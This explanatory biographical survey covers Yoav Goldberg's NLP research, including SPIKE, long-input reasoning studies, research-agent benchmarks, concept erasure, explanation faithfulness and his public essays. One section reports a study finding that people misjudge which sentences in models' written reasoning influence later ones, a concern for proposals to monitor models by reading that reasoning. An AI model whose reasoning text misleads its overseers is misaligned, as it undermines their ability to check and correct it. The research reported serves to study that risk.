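The ERC funded the project, "Information Extraction for Everyone" (iEXTRACT), with a Starting Grant, which it gives to researchers early in their independent careers. According to *Information Extraction for Everyone*, a data sheet that a private website compiled from the EU's open data, the grant was €1,499,354, all of it for Bar-Ilan University. The project was due to end in April 2024, but its last reporting period ran a year past that date.

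Goldberg's proposal starts from the faults of the two existing methods of extracting information. It appears in *Computers learn about human's natural language* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research. In the older method, a user writes rules, such as "find a drug name followed by 'causes' and a symptom". The user can understand and change these rules, but has to foresee every way a writer might phrase the fact. The newer method trains a machine-learning system on marked examples. It handles varied phrasing better, but it requires technical skill and a great many examples, and the user cannot control what the system extracts.

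Goldberg wanted to return to rules and let the computer deal with the variety of language. A doctor or lawyer would supply knowledge of the subject, and the system would supply the grammar. He planned four components:

- a representation of sentences that hides much of their grammatical complexity
- algorithms that produce this representation from text
- a simple language for writing rules about it
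- AI components that infer what the user is looking for and suggest useful examples

### How SPIKE searches

The main product was SPIKE, a search system that Goldberg's group built at AI2 Israel. Unlike an ordinary search engine, which returns documents, SPIKE returns the words the user asked for from every matching sentence and adds up the results. Goldberg and his colleagues call this extractive search.

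In *Syntactic Search by Example* (2020), Micah Shlain, Goldberg and colleagues let users search by writing an example sentence and marking parts of it, so they don't need to know any grammatical terms. A doctor who wants a list of diseases and the symptoms they cause might type "anaemia causes fatigue", mark "anaemia" and "fatigue" as the words to capture, and mark "causes" as a word that has to appear. SPIKE parses the example and keeps the part of the dependency tree that connects the marked words, which here is a verb with its subject and object. It then looks for the same structure in a collection of already parsed sentences.

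| Sentence in the collection | Disease captured | Symptom captured |
|---|---|---|
| Lyme disease often causes joint pain. | Lyme disease | joint pain |
| Sarcoidosis, which mainly affects the lungs, also causes fever. | sarcoidosis | fever |
| Doctors discussed the causes of fatigue. | no match | no match |

In the second sentence, several words separate the disease from the verb, but the tree still links them directly. The third sentence contains two words from the example, but "causes" is a noun there.

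Dependency trees don't always contain the link a user needs. In "anaemia tends to cause fatigue", an ordinary tree links "anaemia" to "tends" rather than "cause", so the pattern above would miss it. Aryeh Tiktinsky, Goldberg and Tsarfaty wrote pyBART, a program that adds missing links like this one. SPIKE also accepts patterns over sequences of words and ordinary keyword searches, for cases where grammar is of little help.

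Researchers outside computer science used SPIKE to build collections of facts about plants, nanotechnology-based cancer treatments, and combinations of cancer drugs. The most direct comparison with a language model was in *Identifying symptom etiologies using syntactic patterns and large language models*, a medical study that Hillel Taub-Tabib, Goldberg and twelve co-authors published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. They searched the literature for conditions that can cause a given set of symptoms, including rare ones a doctor might not think of. According to the project's final report, CORDIS's *Information Extraction for Everyone*, the SPIKE-based system covered significantly more causes than GPT, including many that GPT's answers left out.

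The final report gives no figures for this comparison. The comparison also concerns coverage, and a longer list helps a doctor only if the added causes are correct. Still, the result is plausible, because a system that searches every sentence in a collection has an advantage over a model that relies on its training, especially for conditions that few articles mention.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, halfway through the grant. SPIKE still found things that chatbots missed, but potential users lost interest in it. According to the final report, experts had previously been willing to spend time learning a specialised tool, but now expected the system to understand requests in their own words and demanded more than the technology could provide.

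Goldberg's group kept the grant's aim but changed the method. One new goal was to let people search by description. For example, someone might want every paragraph that mentions a lung disease together with a possible treatment. A keyword search for "lung disease" misses a paragraph that only names asthma or sarcoidosis. The group defined this kind of search as a new task, built a benchmark (a standard test), and trained models for it. A bibliography of his work, *Yoav Goldberg*, lists another paper on the subject, *NER Retriever*, from September 2025.

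The group also used language models to organise large collections of documents. In *Knowledge Navigator* (2024), Uri Katz, Mosh Levy and Goldberg presented a system that could arrange a thousand papers on one topic into a hierarchy of subtopics for a reader to browse.

The same change is visible in Paper Finder, a tool for searching scientific literature that Ai2 (2025) announced in its April newsletter. The user types an ordinary request. The program divides it into parts, searches for papers, follows their citations, assesses which ones are relevant and runs further searches based on the results. It then briefly explains why each paper fits the request. Bragg and colleagues credit Goldberg and four others with the paper-finding agent in Ai2's Asta project and the test for it.

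The group needed to know what language models could do reliably before depending on them in such tools. According to the final report, the models fall far short of their promise. CORDIS lists about 60 publications under the grant, on subjects as distant from search as sign language, and only some of them are relevant to this finding. The most relevant is a study of how much text a model can use at once.

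### The effect of longer inputs

By 2024, developers were advertising models that accepted very long inputs. Earlier tests had found that models often struggled with long texts, but those tests changed the task along with the length, so it was hard to tell which of the two caused the errors. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, kept the task the same and changed only the length. (This is Mosh Levy, not the Omer Levy of the word-vector papers.)

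Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg wrote 300 true-or-false questions, each of which requires two facts. In one type, the model might be told that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie, and it has to decide whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Another type gives a person's location and a property of the room, and the last gives two facts and a logical rule. They invented the names and facts, so a model could not answer from memory. They expanded each fact into a paragraph, for a total of about 250 tokens, and then added irrelevant text until the input reached 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens.

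The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, fell from 92% on the shortest inputs to 68% at 3,000 tokens. Guessing would score about 50%. An input of 3,000 tokens is a few pages of text, much less than the models' maximum input length.

To test whether part of the difficulty was finding the two facts among irrelevant text, the team filled the input with copies of the two relevant paragraphs, leaving nothing to search through. Accuracy still fell, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant text. Passages from unrelated books mostly lowered accuracy more than paragraphs about other people's ages or rooms did, although the team had expected the book passages to be easier to ignore.

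Asking the models to reason step by step raised most scores but did not generally stop the decline. The benefit grew with input length only for GPT-4, and the instruction lowered Gemini Pro's accuracy on longer inputs. As inputs grew, most models more often gave the answer before the reasoning, which defeats the purpose of the instruction. They also more often failed to repeat both relevant facts in their reasoning. Both faults were associated with wrong answers, with odds ratios of 3.6 and 3.1 respectively.

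Developers often supported their claims about long inputs by showing that a model predicted the next word well in long texts. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg tested next-word prediction and reasoning on the same inputs. As the inputs grew longer, next-word accuracy rose while reasoning accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.95. Good prediction therefore did not show that a model could reason over everything it had read. The experiment did not explain the decline in reasoning, and it used only three simple kinds of question, so the size of the decline in other tasks remains unknown.

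### Long answers and research tasks

MoNaCo instead tests the ability to gather many facts to answer one question. Its eight authors include Goldberg, Tsarfaty and Tomer Wolfson, who led the work as an intern at Ai2. The benchmark has 1,315 questions. Wolfson and colleagues asked paid workers to imagine a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur cook, and write questions that would interest that person. One question is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a female leader. Answering it takes evidence from 719 Wikipedia pages. Answering a question takes 43 pages on average, with a median of 12.

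No single worker could reasonably answer such questions, so the team broke them into about 90,000 small ones. For the question about parties, workers would look up individual parties and leaders, and a program would combine their answers.

Wolfson and colleagues then tested 15 models. The best, OpenAI's o3, reached an F1 score of 61.2 and answered only 38.7% of the questions perfectly. Its precision (the share of its answers that were correct) was 68%, and its recall (the share of the correct answers that it gave) was about 60%. In a separate test on questions with lists as answers, GPT-4o's precision stayed at 75–80%, but its recall fell sharply as the correct list became longer. The study of symptoms had also found that GPT left out much of a long list.

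In the main test, the models had to answer from memory. When the team gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 all the necessary evidence, their scores rose by about ten points but stayed below 59. Giving them the first 20 results of a keyword search instead lowered their scores by more than 12 points. The team did not test systems that search repeatedly and refine their queries, as Paper Finder does, so the results are weak evidence of what a user of such a system could have achieved in 2025.

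AstaBench tests such systems on more than 2,400 problems in finding and summarising papers, writing code, analysing data and carrying out whole research projects. Bragg and colleagues gave agents access to the same collection of papers, cut off at a fixed date, and recorded the cost of each answer as well as its quality. Without these controls, an agent might score higher only because it had better sources or spent more on computing.

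The best of 57 agents was Ai2's own Asta v0, with an overall score of 53.0%. A simple general-purpose agent running on GPT-5 scored 44.0%. The best systems scored around 80% on questions about the literature, but no agent exceeded 34% on data analysis. Whole projects were harder still because errors accumulate, and no agent completed every step of an experiment more than 5% of the time. An agent with a 70% chance of completing each step would complete all ten steps of an experiment only about 3% of the time.

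Paper Finder scored much higher than its nearest rival at finding papers. Goldberg's group had helped to design one of the two tests used, but the other, on biomedical papers, came from outside Ai2, which makes the result more convincing. But several of Ai2's other specialised agents got worse when the team replaced their underlying model with GPT-5, while the simple general agent improved greatly. Bragg and colleagues suggest that specialised designs may lose some of their value if this continues. SPIKE had also lost its users to a general-purpose system, but because that system was more convenient.

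### The verdict and newer models

The final report covers work up to April 2025, and developers have since replaced the models that Goldberg and his colleagues tested. The strongest models of late 2026 complete long programming and research tasks that the models of 2024 could not, so low scores from that period are a poor guide to what models can do now.

The effect of surrounding text has proved more persistent. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested four newer models on mathematical olympiad problems, which are far harder than the questions in *Same Task, More Tokens*. The models did 9–15% worse when a problem came with a long stretch of other text, or as one part of a larger task, than when it came alone. They also reasoned at less length, in some conditions writing up to 74% fewer tokens on the same problems. The difference in difficulty rules out a direct comparison with the 24-point fall of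 2024, and none of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026. But the result supports a narrower version of the final report's verdict, that unrelated text can still affect how well models do a task, even though they can now do much more than the report allowed.

### Whether people can follow a model's reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Users may read it as an account of how the model reached its answer, and some researchers have proposed monitoring models by reading it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influence a later one.

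They defined influence by removal. Let *M* be the model, *q* the question, and s₁, s₂ and so on the sentences of the reasoning. An earlier sentence s_c influences a later sentence s_t if

M(q, s₁ … s_t−1) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_t−1 without s_c)

where ≉ means that the two outputs differ in meaning. In other words, the researchers deleted one sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the next sentence again. They turned off random variation, so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model judged whether the new sentence meant the same as the old one, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements by hand.

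The texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which had solved 15 school arithmetic problems. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question presented a sentence from a text and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced it. The question also showed how the later sentence would begin if the influential one were missing.

The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither taking longer over a question nor having a scientific background helped. On half of the questions, most participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. They scored 37.8% on texts from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on those from Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that the text misled them.

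One failure involved a problem about a man who runs several 60-metre sprints. The later sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres, so a reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres. The correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model started its next sentence differently.

The example also shows a limit of the method. The problem itself gives the figure of 60 metres, so it is still available to the model after the researchers delete the sentence that repeats it. A sentence can therefore contribute to the reasoning but count as having no influence if the same information appears elsewhere. The participants may have been looking for the source of the information, while the test measured which deletion would change the next sentence. The study shows that people cannot predict the effect of a deletion, but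 not that they misunderstand the argument as a whole.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg recommend investigating reasoning texts rather than taking them at face value as explanations. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that written reasoning helps a model reach its answer but does not faithfully explain the computation behind it, even though people can sometimes read the text as a logical sequence of steps.

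## Students, co-authors, honours and public essays

Goldberg did much of his research at Bar-Ilan with doctoral students and with a few older colleagues he had known since his own student days or his time at Google.

### Students and long-term partners

Omer Levy, Goldberg's co-author on the word2vec analysis, finished his doctorate in July 2016. Ido Dagan and Goldberg jointly supervised his thesis, *Understanding word embeddings*, according to the university's record. The thesis connected word vectors with textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, as "a dog chased a cat" implies "an animal chased a cat".

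Yanai Elazar, a doctoral student of Goldberg's at Bar-Ilan University, studied information that speakers leave out and listeners fill in, such as the unit of speed in "I was going 90 down the highway" or the currency in "this is not worth more than 90". He received a Google PhD Fellowship in 2020, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bar-Ilan doctoral student receives Google PhD Fellowship*, which also identifies Goldberg as his supervisor. Elazar was later a postdoctoral researcher at Ai2 and the University of Washington, and Bar-Ilan now lists him as an assistant professor.

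Goldberg also supervised Shauli Ravfogel, who won a Bloomberg fellowship for 2022–2023, according to Bar-Ilan University's *Prestigious Fellowship Awarded to Bar-Ilan PhD Student* (2022). In December 2024 Ravfogel announced that he had completed his doctorate and was joining New York University's Center for Data Science as a faculty fellow.

Goldberg also advised two students at the Technion in Haifa. Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* lists Guy Kushilevitz, who took a master's degree in 2021, and Gail Weiss, who took a doctorate in 2023, co-advised by Eran Yahav. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can compute. A RASP program for a task such as sorting gives an upper limit on how many layers a transformer needs for that task.

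Hila Gonen earned her doctorate in the same Bar-Ilan laboratory, wrote several papers with Goldberg, and became an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia in August 2025. Roee Aharoni, now a research scientist at Google Tel Aviv, wrote two papers with Goldberg in 2017, including one on a translation system that produces a parse tree along with the translated sentence. Amit Moryossef worked with Goldberg on sign language. In 2023 they and four colleagues released a program that turns written German, French or Italian into the corresponding Swiss sign language. It converts the text into a sequence of labels for signs, looks up the body movements for each, and joins them into a video.

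Among Goldberg's older colleagues, Elhadad, his doctoral supervisor, worked with him on most of the early Hebrew tools. Dagan contributed expertise in how texts imply one another and developed Bar-Ilan's introductory NLP course with Goldberg. Tsarfaty worked with him on the joint Hebrew parser of 2008 and later on *HeQ* (2023), a Hebrew reading test for language models. Goldberg and Nivre's work on dynamic oracles built on Nivre's parsing method.

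### Removing gender from vectors

Word vectors pick up associations from the text they are trained on, such as nurses with women and doctors with men. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to correct this. They treated the difference between the vectors for words such as "he" and "she" as a gender direction, and removed that direction from the vectors for words that should be neutral, so that "nurse" was equally far from "he" and "she".

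In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg showed that this and one other method mostly hid the bias. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors. A clustering program then sorted the corrected vectors for these words into two groups without information about gender. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words under Bolukbasi's method and 85.6% under the other, compared with 50% expected by chance. "Nurse" had moved away from "she", but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver", which had moved with it.

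The lesson was that one direction, chosen in advance, does not contain all the information about gender. Ravfogel, Elazar, Gonen and colleagues (2020), with Goldberg as the last author, therefore let the data choose the directions. Their method, described in *Null It Out*, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier consists of a direction *w*, and its answer depends only on the product w · x for each vector *x*.
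2. Remove that direction from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier predicts gender better than guessing.

The formula for the second step is

x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

With w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the product w · x is 3 and w · w is 1. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Every vector altered this way has a zero in the first position, so the first classifier gives the same answer for all of them. The second position may still reveal gender. If the next classifier uses the direction (0, 1), removing that direction too leaves (0, 0), which erases all other information about the word. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, so the method can remove many directions before it does comparable damage.

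On a standard set of English word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% afterwards. The vectors still did well on tests of word similarity. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried the method on a program that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The method reduced the difference between the program's accuracy for men and for women, but made the program somewhat less accurate overall.

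The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still recovered gender from the altered word vectors with 85% accuracy. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Goldberg and two colleagues extended the method to protect against some non-linear classifiers, but it did not protect against other kinds.

Removing information from vectors also may not hide it from another program that uses them. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a linear program that chooses between two answers cannot recover the removed information. With more than two answers, it sometimes can. Suppose women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so standard training of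 a linear gender classifier ends with a 50% guess for everyone. But a linear program that assigns people to four professions can give each point its own profession, which then reveals the person's gender. An employer who removes gender from applicants' vectors therefore cannot be sure that a later program will treat men and women alike.

The method has been more dependable as a research tool. A classifier may find information in a model's vectors even if the model never uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg tested for use by removing grammatical properties from BERT's vectors and checking whether its predictions changed. They found that how easily a classifier could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it. This weakens conclusions from the probing studies Goldberg had helped start a few years earlier.

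People can't read vectors, so it is hard to tell what removing information from one has changed. Avitan, Cotterell, Goldberg and Ravfogel (2025) developed a way to turn an altered vector back into a sentence, so that researchers can see which words the change affected. They also used the new sentences as extra training data to reduce bias in classifiers.

Bias remains a problem in current systems. Gonen gives the example of a user who asks what salary a friend should expect and tends to get a lower figure if the friend has a traditionally female name (UBC Computer Science, 2025).

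### When an explanation is faithful

Many programs are meant to explain a model's answer, for instance by highlighting the words that mattered most. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation highlights a low income, a bank clerk would find the explanation plausible even though it is not faithful.

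Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness, because the raters don't know how the model works. They also reject comparing the explanation with the words a person would have highlighted, because a model may reach the right answer for a reason no person would use, and a faithful explanation would then look wrong.

They found that existing tests of faithfulness rested on three assumptions, which researchers seldom stated:

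- Two models that give the same answers reason in the same way.
- A model that gives similar answers to similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

A common test based on the third assumption is to delete the highlighted words and check whether the answer changes. This can mislead if the words only matter in combination, as in "not bad", where deleting either word changes the meaning of the other.

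Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful or not. Every useful explanation simplifies, so a critic can nearly always find a case where it differs from the model's computation. Their approach is more realistic, but it leaves researchers without an agreed measure of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg did not supply one.

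Readers can also misunderstand an accurate explanation. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Hendrik Schuff, Jacovi, Goldberg and colleagues showed people sentences with each word coloured according to its importance. The participants' judgements of importance depended partly on irrelevant features such as word length, even though the colours showed it directly.

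This matters in practice because it affects trust. *Prerequisites, Causes and Goals of Human Trust in AI* (Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Goldberg, 2021) defines trust in terms of a particular contract, such as a medical program being equally accurate for all patients. A person trusts the program if they expect it to meet the contract and accept the risk that it won't. Their trust is warranted only if it results from the program's ability to meet the contract. By this definition, a persuasive but unfaithful explanation is harmful because it would raise trust equally in a good program and a bad one.

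*State over Tokens* applies the distinction to the reasoning that newer models write out. It proposes treating this text as the model's working state, which carries results from one step of the computation to the next, rather than as an explanation. The model may therefore use the words differently from how a reader would understand them.

### Honours

Goldberg's CV lists his awards up to April 2017, including Bar-Ilan University's Wolf Prize for Outstanding MSc Students and its Negev Scholarship for Outstanding PhD Students.

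| Year | Award | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Wolf Prize for outstanding master's students | none specified |
| 2009 | Negev Scholarship, Ben-Gurion University | doctoral studies |
| 2011 | Best paper, RECOMB (computational biology) | predicting the structure of RNA, with Elhadad and two others |
| 2012 | Best student paper, ACL student workshop | adapting a parser to a new subject area, with Raphael Cohen and Elhadad |
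| 2014 | Best paper, CoNLL | word analogies, with Omer Levy |
| 2016 | Best short paper, NAACL | shortening sentences with the help of eye-tracking data, with Sigrid Klerke and Anders Søgaard |
| 2016 | Outstanding paper, ACL | detecting that one word names a kind of another, with Vered Shwartz and Dagan |
| 2017 | Krill Prize for excellence in scientific research, Wolf Foundation | none specified |

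ACL, NAACL and CoNLL are NLP conferences. The CoNLL paper, *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, dealt with analogy questions such as "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" The usual method looked for the word *x* with the highest value of

sim(x, England) − sim(x, London) + sim(x, Baghdad)

where "sim" measures how similar two vectors are. Levy and Goldberg noticed that one large term could outweigh the others. Suppose the three similarities are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.24 for "Mosul", and 0.05, 0.04 and 0.21 for "Iraq". The sums are 0.24 and 0.22, so the method answers "Mosul", simply because it resembles "Baghdad" so much. They multiplied the first and third terms and divided by the second. "Mosul" still gets 0.24, but "Iraq" now gets about 0.26 and wins. Levy and Goldberg concluded that word2vec preserved patterns already present in count-based vectors.

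### Public essays

Goldberg reached a wider audience with his essays, in which he often objected to exaggerated claims. In June 2017, he attacked *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, a paper from the Montreal laboratory MILA. Its method was to train one network to produce text and another to distinguish that text from real sentences. According to Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017), Goldberg objected that the title referred to natural language, although some of the tests used sentences from small artificial grammars, and not all of those sentences were grammatical. He feared that researchers would cite the paper anyway because of the laboratory's reputation.

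Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied that fields need time to learn each other's methods and that posting papers before review makes science more efficient. Goldberg answered that he objected to the abuse of the system, as one might accept patents but oppose patent trolls. LeCun's reply left the complaint about the paper's claims largely unanswered. Reiter (2017), in *Response to Goldberg’s Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, extended that complaint to reviewed work. He had heard a paper at a leading conference about a network trained on text generated by a hand-written program, and the presenter did not know the earlier research.

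In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, written in January 2021, Goldberg (2021) responded to "Stochastic Parrots", a widely discussed paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. He endorsed most of its content but made two objections. He argued that its focus on size was misleading because its concerns about energy, poor training data and bias also applied to small models. He also objected to its assumption that models should reflect the world as its authors wanted it to be. He thought a model should sometimes reproduce its data, slurs included, because historians may want to study prejudice and a filter has to recognise abuse.

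In the best reply to the first objection, a reader who signed as Mark argued that size does matter for understanding a model, since researchers could exhaustively examine one with 100 parameters (adjustable numbers). On the second, a commenter called MadamePratolungo argued that Bender and Gebru wanted carefully chosen and documented data, and that text gathered from the internet does not represent the world. Goldberg replied that he had only meant fidelity to the data. He conceded that current models probably failed at that too, because they overrepresent what is common and underrepresent what is rare.

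Years before 2023, Goldberg told a panel that, with unlimited computing power, he would train a huge language model just to show that it didn't solve everything. In *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) admitted that ChatGPT had solved all the language-understanding problems he had in mind at the time. He attributed this partly to training on instructions, program code and human feedback, which connect words to something outside the text. He still saw weaknesses, including that the models had a poor sense of time and needed more text than is available in most languages, including Hebrew. He also had doubts about their mathematics, but these are now outdated because language models solve research problems in the field.

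In the same essay, Goldberg lists the models' unknown effects on society among the arguments he considers true but beside the point. He answers that any new technology has unknown effects, and that people should find out what they are and try to be careful. That is a reason to study the models, but it doesn't settle how quickly companies should release them.

In April 2023, Goldberg (2023) asked why developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, when they could train them to imitate answers people wrote. He credited his explanation, which concerns factual questions, to John Schulman of OpenAI. Imitating a human answer that contains facts the model has not learned teaches it to answer even when it lacks the facts. Rewarding correct answers and penalising invented ones can instead teach it to say "I don't know".

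He returned to the subject of exaggerated claims about AI in February 2024, after Google DeepMind presented a system that played fast chess at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. Goldberg (2024) had at first called the result crazy and interesting, but he was less impressed after a closer reading. He described many online reactions as over the top. They drew sweeping conclusions about what AI could learn, which he noted the paper itself did not claim.
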